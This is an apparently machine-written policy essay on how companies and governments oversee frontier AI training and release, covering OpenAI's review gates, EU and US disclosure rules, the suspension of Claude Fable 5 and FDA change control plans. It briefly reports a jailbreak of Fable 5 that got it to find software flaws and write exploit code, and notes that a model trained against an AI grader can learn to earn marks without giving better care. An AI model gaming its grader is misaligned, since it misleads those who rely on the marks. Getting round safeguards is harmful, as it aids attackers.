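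Staff may also be reluctant to talk to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had wanted more outside oversight. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this. Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outsider will probably be careful about what they tell other outsiders.

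None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own procedures. Transluce comes closest, because it will see safety-case documents and, in a second assessment planned for early 2027, information on how test results affect release decisions. An auditor in Fraser's position would want the whole file for one run: the safety document, the dissent, the training team's reply, the vetoes and the date of each.

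ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements also support OpenAI's commitment to independent assessments under the voluntary White House accord it signed in September. That commitment is easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

### The competition objection

Developers' main argument against strict gates is that a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Stopping may not make the world any safer, because a less careful company could build the same thing a few months later.

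In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment didn't raise the overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first of its kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development as a standard part of such policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy also called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

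When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and its protections against them.

Risk Reports disclose more to the public than OpenAI's training guidelines require. The guidelines give internal bodies and auditors access to the safety document, but promise the public only the results of investigations into serious incidents. Anthropic's policy is now a weaker check on training than it was before, because Anthropic could report that its safeguards were inadequate and keep training as long as a rival was close behind. OpenAI's guidelines include a clear power to refuse approval.

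The objection has some force against long pauses. OpenAI said its 11-day pause in September hurt its competitive position, and a rival willing to keep working could gain far more from a year-long pause. But a promise to pause only when ahead fails in a close race, when it is most needed. The company also has to judge its lead without knowing what its rivals are developing.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure, because showing an auditor the full risks of a training run need not delay it. The competitive danger of disclosure is that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. Companies do worry about this, but they can manage it with confidentiality rules and supervised computers, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot.

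### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If no developer wants to stop alone, they could all stop at the same point. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed this on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complain that they must make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. They want developers to agree on successive levels of capability and to go past each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

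They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 1.7 has a perplexity of about 5.5, which means its next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.5, its perplexity is about 4.5.

Developers can forecast perplexity before a large run, so they would know roughly when a model would reach a threshold. Comparing perplexity between companies is harder, because they would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

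Perplexity is also, like loss, an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Two models with the same pre-training, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, could fall on the same side of a perplexity threshold but pose different risks. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity and would probably have to rely on them in difficult cases.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor the model reliably. This order is sensible because the evidence for later safety cases depends on being able to see what the model is doing.

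The proposal doesn't specify a figure for the first threshold, who would take the measurements, or what would happen to a developer that went ahead anyway. In September OpenAI had proposed international technical standards that it said were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, even though the figures are competitively sensitive, hoping to establish a shared measure.

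## What governments are told before training and release

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get approval before training or selling a frontier model. The EU requires notice of large models, sometimes before training starts. The US government asks for voluntary access shortly before release, and some states make developers publish safety documents. Governments can therefore learn a good deal in advance, even though developers don't need their approval. In June 2026 the US government still used its powers over exports to stop a model three days after its release.

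### Notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would have been below that threshold. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a developer would reach the threshold after spending about $16 million on pre-training.

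The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It need not describe what the model might do, what the model will cost or what changes the developer already plans.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, but none of these decisions stops the training.

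When a developer must give notice depends largely on when it "knows" its training run will cross the threshold. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, supports early notice because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computers beforehand, so they can tell before a run ends that it will cross.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 100 days, and has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The framework and the report are in this timeline because of the Code.

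| Date | What the developer does | What the Commission receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Fixes the size of the run and rents the computers | |
| 15 December | | Notice, if the two weeks start on 1 December |
| 19 January 2027 | | The company's safety framework |
| 1 March | Starts pre-training | |
| 6 March | Passes 10²⁵ operations | |
| 20 March | | Notice, if the two weeks start only on 6 March |
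| 9 June | Finishes pre-training | |
| 1 August | Lets its staff use the model | |
| 1 October | Releases the model in the EU | Report on the model's risks |

The earlier date fits the wording of Article 52 much better, since the developer knew on 1 December that it was planning a run twenty times the threshold. If it waited until 20 March, it would already have done 19 per cent of the pre-training, at a cost of about $62 million out of $324 million at DeepSeek's prices. But even the December notice comes two weeks after the rental contract, and if that contract is non-cancellable, the developer has committed the whole sum before notifying the Commission.

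The framework sets out how the company will generally assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and submit it within five working days of doing so. The model report applies the framework to one model, with test results and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. It is the closest thing in European law to the safety cases that developers now write for themselves. But companies can submit it on the day of release, which leaves the Commission no time to read it first.

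Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would mostly use these powers on products that Europeans had already started to rely on.

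IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers models placed on the EU market and excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. A developer that planned to keep its model in-house could argue that it did not have to tell the Commission anything, even though use by its own staff can also be dangerous.

### The American plan for quarterly reports

In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a rule that would have given the government earlier and more regular notice of training runs. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required developers to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months.

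The proposed American reporting rule would have covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). It would also have covered owners of very large computing clusters, whether or not they trained anything. The threshold for training runs was ten times the European one, and a run of that size would cost about $160 million at DeepSeek's prices.

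A developer would first have notified the bureau of a relevant activity. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the developer would have had to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered training plans, protection against theft, ownership of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the results of safety tests. Those tests included checks on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself.

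The imagined developer would have had to include its training run in the report for the quarter ending on 31 December, because training was due to start within six months. If the bureau had sent its questions promptly, it could have had answers before 1 March, but it couldn't have refused the run. The bureau was relying on a law for surveying the industries that supply national defence. It wanted to know whether those industries could use the models safely and what enemies might do with them.

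The bureau had already used the same authority to require developers to answer a survey in January 2024, but it never finalized the quarterly rule. The proposal was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

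This kind of forward-looking report is the closest any of these rules has come to requiring developers to disclose planned modifications. A developer that planned to turn a base model into a much more capable reasoning model within six months might have had to report the plan, but only if the further training counted as a reportable activity.

### The voluntary window before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI models, on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of cyber skill.

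Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Many accounts describe this as a 30-day review before release, but the public usually gets a model after those partners do. The delay to public release can therefore exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

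If the imagined developer gave its model to trusted partners on 1 September, the government could start testing on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The developer could also offer two days or none. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Testing for cyber skill makes more sense than counting training operations, since the size of a training run is a poor guide to whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. But because the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell months before a run whether the government will want to see the result. The order does let developers ask about models still under development, which may help if the government answers early enough.

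The order also rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured that exclusion to avoid "regulatory capture", in which the biggest labs would end up shaping the rules in their own favour.

### State laws

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

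The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, usually every three months. In the imagined case, staff start using the model on 1 August, so a summary that covers it might not arrive until the end of October, after the public has the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's officials can refuse a training run or a release. They can seek penalties from developers that break the disclosure rules, which gives developers a reason to publish a framework and follow it, but not necessarily to write a strict one.

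### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly warned senior officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

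On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

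Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. These accounts are partly compatible. Amodei argued in several calls that the flaw was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn could well have taken that as a refusal.

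Anthropic has the more detailed evidence about the danger, though it produced most of that evidence itself. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If that result is right, someone who used the jailbreak gained little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

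Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the same department, for the assessment. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a suspension over weak safeguards.

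The government may have been worried about something other than the jailbreak. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks. According to Reuters, Lutnick mentioned in his letter the possible use of the model by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A better filter would fix the jailbreak but would not strengthen federal computers, so a company facing a suspension needs to know which problem it has to solve.

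Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stops harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### What earlier disclosure could have changed

The government had information about Fable's risks before 9 June. According to Anthropic, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The company also warned at launch that someone would probably find jailbreaks. Canada's defence department told ministers far less about the Chinook.

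Officials had no agreed standard for how bad a flaw must be to stop a release, and no set date before release on which to apply one. The June order was ten days old, and the scheme it called for did not exist yet. So officials acted when someone brought them a problem. A hold on 8 June would have delayed a product, but the letter of 12 June took away one that people were already using. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in his country were using it.

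The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the technology, and notes that export regulators have classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but his letter covered foreigners from every country. Another company sued on 23 June.

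Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of the first model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. But that argument would apply to most capable models on sale, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak.

Kessler said the department had not needed to consult other agencies, as it must when someone applies for an export licence. He also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. In the same month as the suspension, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a request from the government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). So the government can refuse a release in practice, although it stated in its own order that it isn't creating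 a licence, and developers have to guess what would lead it to refuse.

### Should a release need a licence?

Anthropic objected to the suspension, but in the same statement it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

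The Fable case supports part of this argument. If the government is going to stop releases anyway, a law could at least require it to decide before release, give reasons and allow an appeal. An approval gate would also help with the competition problem in companies' own reviews, because a developer that had to wait would know that its rivals, at least those in the same country, had to wait too.

A licensing body would need a workable test of how serious a jailbreak is, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and refusing any model with a known one would mean refusing every model. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure,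 if Anthropic's tests are right. A jailbreak that worked on the first try and enabled many kinds of attack that no other tool could manage would score high on the first three.

The list is sensible, but large developers drafted it, which is the sort of thing Sacks means by regulatory capture. Anthropic could meet a standard based on thousands of hours of testing, but a company with 50 employees might not, even if its model were no more dangerous. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but someone other than the applicants should decide how strict it should be.

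Dean Ball, a policy writer who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed to a different danger when he said he could not tell whether the Fable order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic was already in court with the government, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute, but outsiders can't check his denial. A licensing office would have the same opportunity to punish a company the government disliked each time that company sought approval for a new model.

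Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the suspension could make labs less open with the government. This may be the most serious objection to a disclosure rule. A company that expects a frank report to lead to a sudden ban has a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely. Published criteria would weaken that incentive, and so would a heavier penalty for hiding a flaw than for reporting one.

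Ball has also argued, with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, for regulating the largest AI companies as a whole instead of regulating models one at a time. A regulator would identify these companies by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research, then examine how they manage risk across all their work. This would address some gaps in the present rules by covering internal use from the first day, as well as models that stay under a compute threshold because they were trained on top of older ones with little additional compute.

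The main weakness of overseeing companies is that a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and regulators could miss a small company that spends little. Governments can combine company oversight with required approval for the riskiest models, much as an airline needs both an operator's certificate and certified aircraft. Supporters of lighter rules would accept company oversight more readily than model approval.

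### Trade secrets and smaller developers

Developers worry that what they tell a government will leak. The size of a planned run, its date and its safety weaknesses would interest competitors and hostile states. The 2024 proposal described such information as extremely sensitive and would have kept it confidential by law. The June order calls for protection against insiders as well as hackers, and the Commission must respect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk.

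This worry is a reasonable basis for keeping reports confidential, but not decisions, because an agency could keep a model's design secret and still publish what it decided and the general reason. Lutnick's letter was private until the press obtained it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

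Compute thresholds are supposed to spare small developers. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to their use in the American plan. One problem is that the thresholds stay fixed as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the pre-training cost of reaching the European threshold would fall from about $16 million to $4 million in four years. The threshold would then cover companies and perhaps universities that aren't frontier developers. California's revenue test avoids this, but it exempts a new company with a very capable model and few sales.

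### Does a safety regulator need to know the cost?

These rules require detailed disclosure about computing and risk but almost none about money. The 2024 proposal listed security, ownership and test results, but not the budget. The EU's documentation rules cover computing, training time and energy use. An official could use those figures to estimate the cost of the final training run, as outsiders did for DeepSeek, but those figures would not reveal the research behind the run, the contracts or the cost of leaving them.

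There is a good reason for omitting the cost. A model's cost doesn't make it safer, but an official who knew that a refusal would waste $324 million might hesitate to refuse. The cost of cancelling HS2 became an argument for finishing it. A regulator responsible only for safety may be better off without that figure, but investors need it because they bear the loss.

Two narrower figures would still help, and one is the budget for safeguards. Monitoring like OpenAI's takes a lot of extra computing, so a developer's promise to do it is credible only if the developer has budgeted for it.

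The other is the cost of delay. Suppose the imagined developer has rented computers to serve its new model from 1 October, at $3 million a day, and must pay whether or not it uses them. A 30-day hold would cost it $90 million even if the tests found nothing wrong. The people writing its risk report in September would know that. A regulator that also knew could ask for the test results in August or, before the developer signed the contract, tell it how long a review was likely to take.

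## Approving planned changes in advance: AI medical devices

A company often needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before it can sell AI software for diagnosing or treating patients. It must apply again for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process works better for a machine that stays the same for ten years than for software that its maker retrains every few months.

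A maker can now include a predetermined change control plan in its first application, describing changes it intends to make later. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency therefore sees planned changes at the first approval stage, unlike Canada's ministers with the Chinook.

### The law and the three parts of a plan

In 2019, FDA proposed approving planned changes to AI medical devices in advance, and it accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this only in December 2022. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval by promising to fix the device later.

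Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The law requires applicants to make that comparison with the original version of the older device, not a version its maker has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, a new device could reach the market by matching changes whose results FDA had never reviewed.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them. Both are recommendations, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

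The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the maker expects to update the software, whether updates happen automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same update. FDA wants a few specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change: what data it will collect, how it will retrain the model, what tests and pass marks it will use, and how it will install the update and tell users. The maker must keep the test data separate from the training data.

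The impact assessment compares each change's benefits with its risks, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effects. For example, a more sensitive model and a scanner with grainier images might each work well alone but produce too many false alarms together.

### Retraining software that reads X-rays

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker plans to retrain it to find more misplaced tubes and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

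FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes and the plan requires the retrained version to find at least 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the test result) would also have to be entirely above 85 per cent.

In a test on 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes, the new version of the software finds 368, or 92 per cent. The interval runs from about 89 to 95 per cent, so the software passes. If the maker had tested only 50 X-rays and the software had found 46, the result would still be 92 per cent, but the interval would run from 84.5 to 99.5 per cent and the software would fail. The plan should therefore fix the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

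It also needs a limit on false alarms, because software could find every misplaced tube by flagging every X-ray. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a misplaced tube. Raising the detection rate from 85 to 90 per cent would find two or three more. If the false-alarm rate also rose from 10 to 20 per cent, another 95 normal X-rays would move up the queue.

| Change to the software | Test in the plan | New application? |
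|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays from the same kinds of patient | Finds at least 90% of misplaced tubes, with no more false alarms | No |
| Accept images from new X-ray machines | Matches its accuracy on the old machines, within a set margin | No |
| Retrain, but use a different method to decide which tubes were really misplaced | The maker can no longer run the agreed test | Yes |
| Also look for collapsed lungs | None | Yes |

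In FDA's example, the collapsed-lung feature is as accurate as the feeding-tube feature, and the maker trained it on the same images. It still needs a new application because the plan didn't include it. The row on the different method adapts another FDA example, about ventilator software, in which the maker had listed the change but couldn't follow the agreed protocol.

A margin can also let performance slip over time. If each update is allowed to be two points less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points even though each one passed. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with the original as well as the version before it, which exposes the decline.

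Repeated attempts are harder to deal with, because each one gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5 per cent and a maker tries ten bad updates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. FDA wants makers to record failures and not to install an update that fails. But a maker can then train another version, so a good plan would also limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark with each one.

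One real example is the plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The makers kept each patient's data in only one set, so the software could not be tested on people whose data it had learned from. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

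### What the agency gives up

A maker with an accepted plan has to commit to its pass marks before it has results, so it can't set them to suit a version it has already tested.

In return, FDA gives up its chance to see the results before the update reaches patients. The maker keeps the records, and if it later applies for a different change, it summarises the updates already made, but FDA doesn't intend to review them again. If a maker departs from its plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seek to seize the product or obtain a court order. But FDA first has to learn of the departure, for instance through an inspection or reports of harm.

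FDA can also approve a device without approving the plan for changing it. If FDA has unresolved objections to the plan, it can approve the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The maker can then sell the finished device but must apply again before making significant changes.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

In 2024, FDA authorised 168 AI devices, of which 28 (about 17 per cent) had a plan for future changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. FDA finalised its first guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

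The 2024 share represents the whole market poorly. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, and many of their makers applied before Congress wrote plans into law. The count also does not show whether the plans set demanding tests.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will learn of updates, though makers can leave out trade secrets. But the summaries often lack more basic information. Only 77 of the 168 summaries for 2024 gave the sex, race or ethnicity of patients, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity. A doctor who can't tell which patients the original software was tested on can hardly judge whether the test for an update is good enough.

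FDA advises makers to leave changes they haven't yet installed off the product's label, since users might think the software already has them. That is sensible, but it means a hospital that wants to know about planned changes has to rely on the public summary or ask the maker.

### Planned changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk AI system on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the company needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

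Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents at the first assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

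The EU rule is broader than the American one. The United States leaves such rules to sector-specific agencies, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains, while the AI Act covers continual learning in high-risk systems of every kind. Medical AI must also satisfy Europe's existing device laws, according to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), so a change exempt under the AI Act could still need a check under those laws.

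The value of the exemption depends partly on who does the assessment. An outside body assesses most AI medical devices in Europe, but for many other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the company does its own assessment. The company can then both write and approve the list of permitted changes, so the list records its plans more than it restricts them.

### Could the method cover general-purpose models?

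Approving planned changes in advance may be worth trying for general-purpose models because developers update them often and plan some of the updates well ahead. A developer might know when it asks for approval that it will add newer text to the training data, support more languages and tighten its filters. It could attach a change plan, with tests of dangerous abilities and a limit for each, to the model report it already gives the European Commission. Officials would then have more time for larger changes, such as a long reinforcement-learning run.

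Safeguards may be the best place to start approving changes in advance. A stricter filter can also stop harmless requests, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5. A plan could set a minimum for the attacks a new filter must block and a maximum for the harmless requests it may refuse. A developer could then install an improved filter within hours of it passing the tests, without waiting for another decision.

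New abilities are much harder to approve in advance. In another FDA example, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker retrains it to detect instability better and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker must submit a new application before offering the prediction feature, and can limit the software to its approved purpose until then.

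Unlike an AI medical device, a general-purpose model has no narrow purpose. If retraining makes it better at finding software flaws, its users can exploit that ability from the first day, whether or not the developer planned or advertised it. The cost of an update also doesn't reliably predict how much it will improve the model, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1-Zero showed.

### No agreed test that a change is harmless

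The FDA faces a smaller version of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy, and took comments until 19 October. According to MedTech Dive, the agency wrote in the paper that such devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs to test.

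FDA has suggested evaluating AI medical devices in a way similar to how doctors qualify. A device would undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety, and some devices would then go through trials in realistic settings. After a change, the maker could repeat the original tests, possibly under a change control plan, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

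Repeating the tests can show that a device has got worse at something they cover, but it can't rule out a new fault elsewhere. If an updated model passes 3,000 test conversations without one dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that handles ten million conversations a day could give 10,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and attackers will deliberately write ones that don't.

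Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA doesn't explain how makers should set requirements for devices whose answers vary. She thinks change control plans could help, but notes that performance may drift without any distinct modification. A plan that depends on someone deciding to make a change would miss that drift.

Doctors also cannot read every answer in a large test, so makers increasingly want another language model to grade the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that graders from different model families can share the same errors. Training against a grader can also teach a model to earn higher marks without giving better care. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from preprints. But FDA's guidance on change plans has no thresholds for validating such graders, and the paper sensibly proposes an independent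 clinical evaluation of any change a grader has selected.

### When someone else changes the model

A medical product built on another developer's model can also change when that developer updates the model without asking the product's maker. Covington reports that FDA wants advice on contracts and technical controls for detecting and handling such updates. The maker could, for instance, insist on keeping a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one.

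FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their models and promise to give notice of updates. The regulator would then hear about planned changes from the company making them. But Innolitics notes that the agency recognises developers have limited incentive to disclose.

Makers can reduce the difficulty by limiting what the language model does. In December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the treatment. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that FDA has authorised no generative AI devices. The two sources may disagree about whether a product counts as generative AI when a fixed protocol makes its medical decisions.

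FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours this trade because a study before launch tests only one version of the software. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring catches faults that no one thought to test for, but only after the software has reached patients.

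How much harm a change approved in advance can do depends partly on whether the maker can undo it. FDA suggests that makers consider when they would return a device to its previous version. A developer that runs a general-purpose model on its own computers could restore the previous version within hours. A developer that lets people download the model can't take back their copies, so approving its updates in advance would be much riskier.

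## What investors were shown: Anthropic's 2026 share offering

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, in the largest share offering on record. An American company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had committed about $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and that AI could threaten humanity.

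The buyers therefore knew far more than Canada's ministers did when first approving the Chinook. But Anthropic had already signed the contracts, and a catastrophe would also harm people who bought no shares.

### From the first filing to the first trade

On 1 June Anthropic sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The draft was confidential, and Anthropic (2026) announced little beyond the filing itself.

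| Date in 2026 | What happened | Commitments disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft goes to the SEC | Table of obligations blank |
| 29 September | Reuters reports on a confidential prospectus | At least $518 billion |
| 26 October | Anthropic files publicly | Table still blank, but the text describes large contracts |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the filing | $895.4 billion, plus $150–175 billion of possible payments |
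| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range of $70 to $78 | $900.9 billion |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares at $83 | |
| 19 November | Trading opens at $111.50 | |

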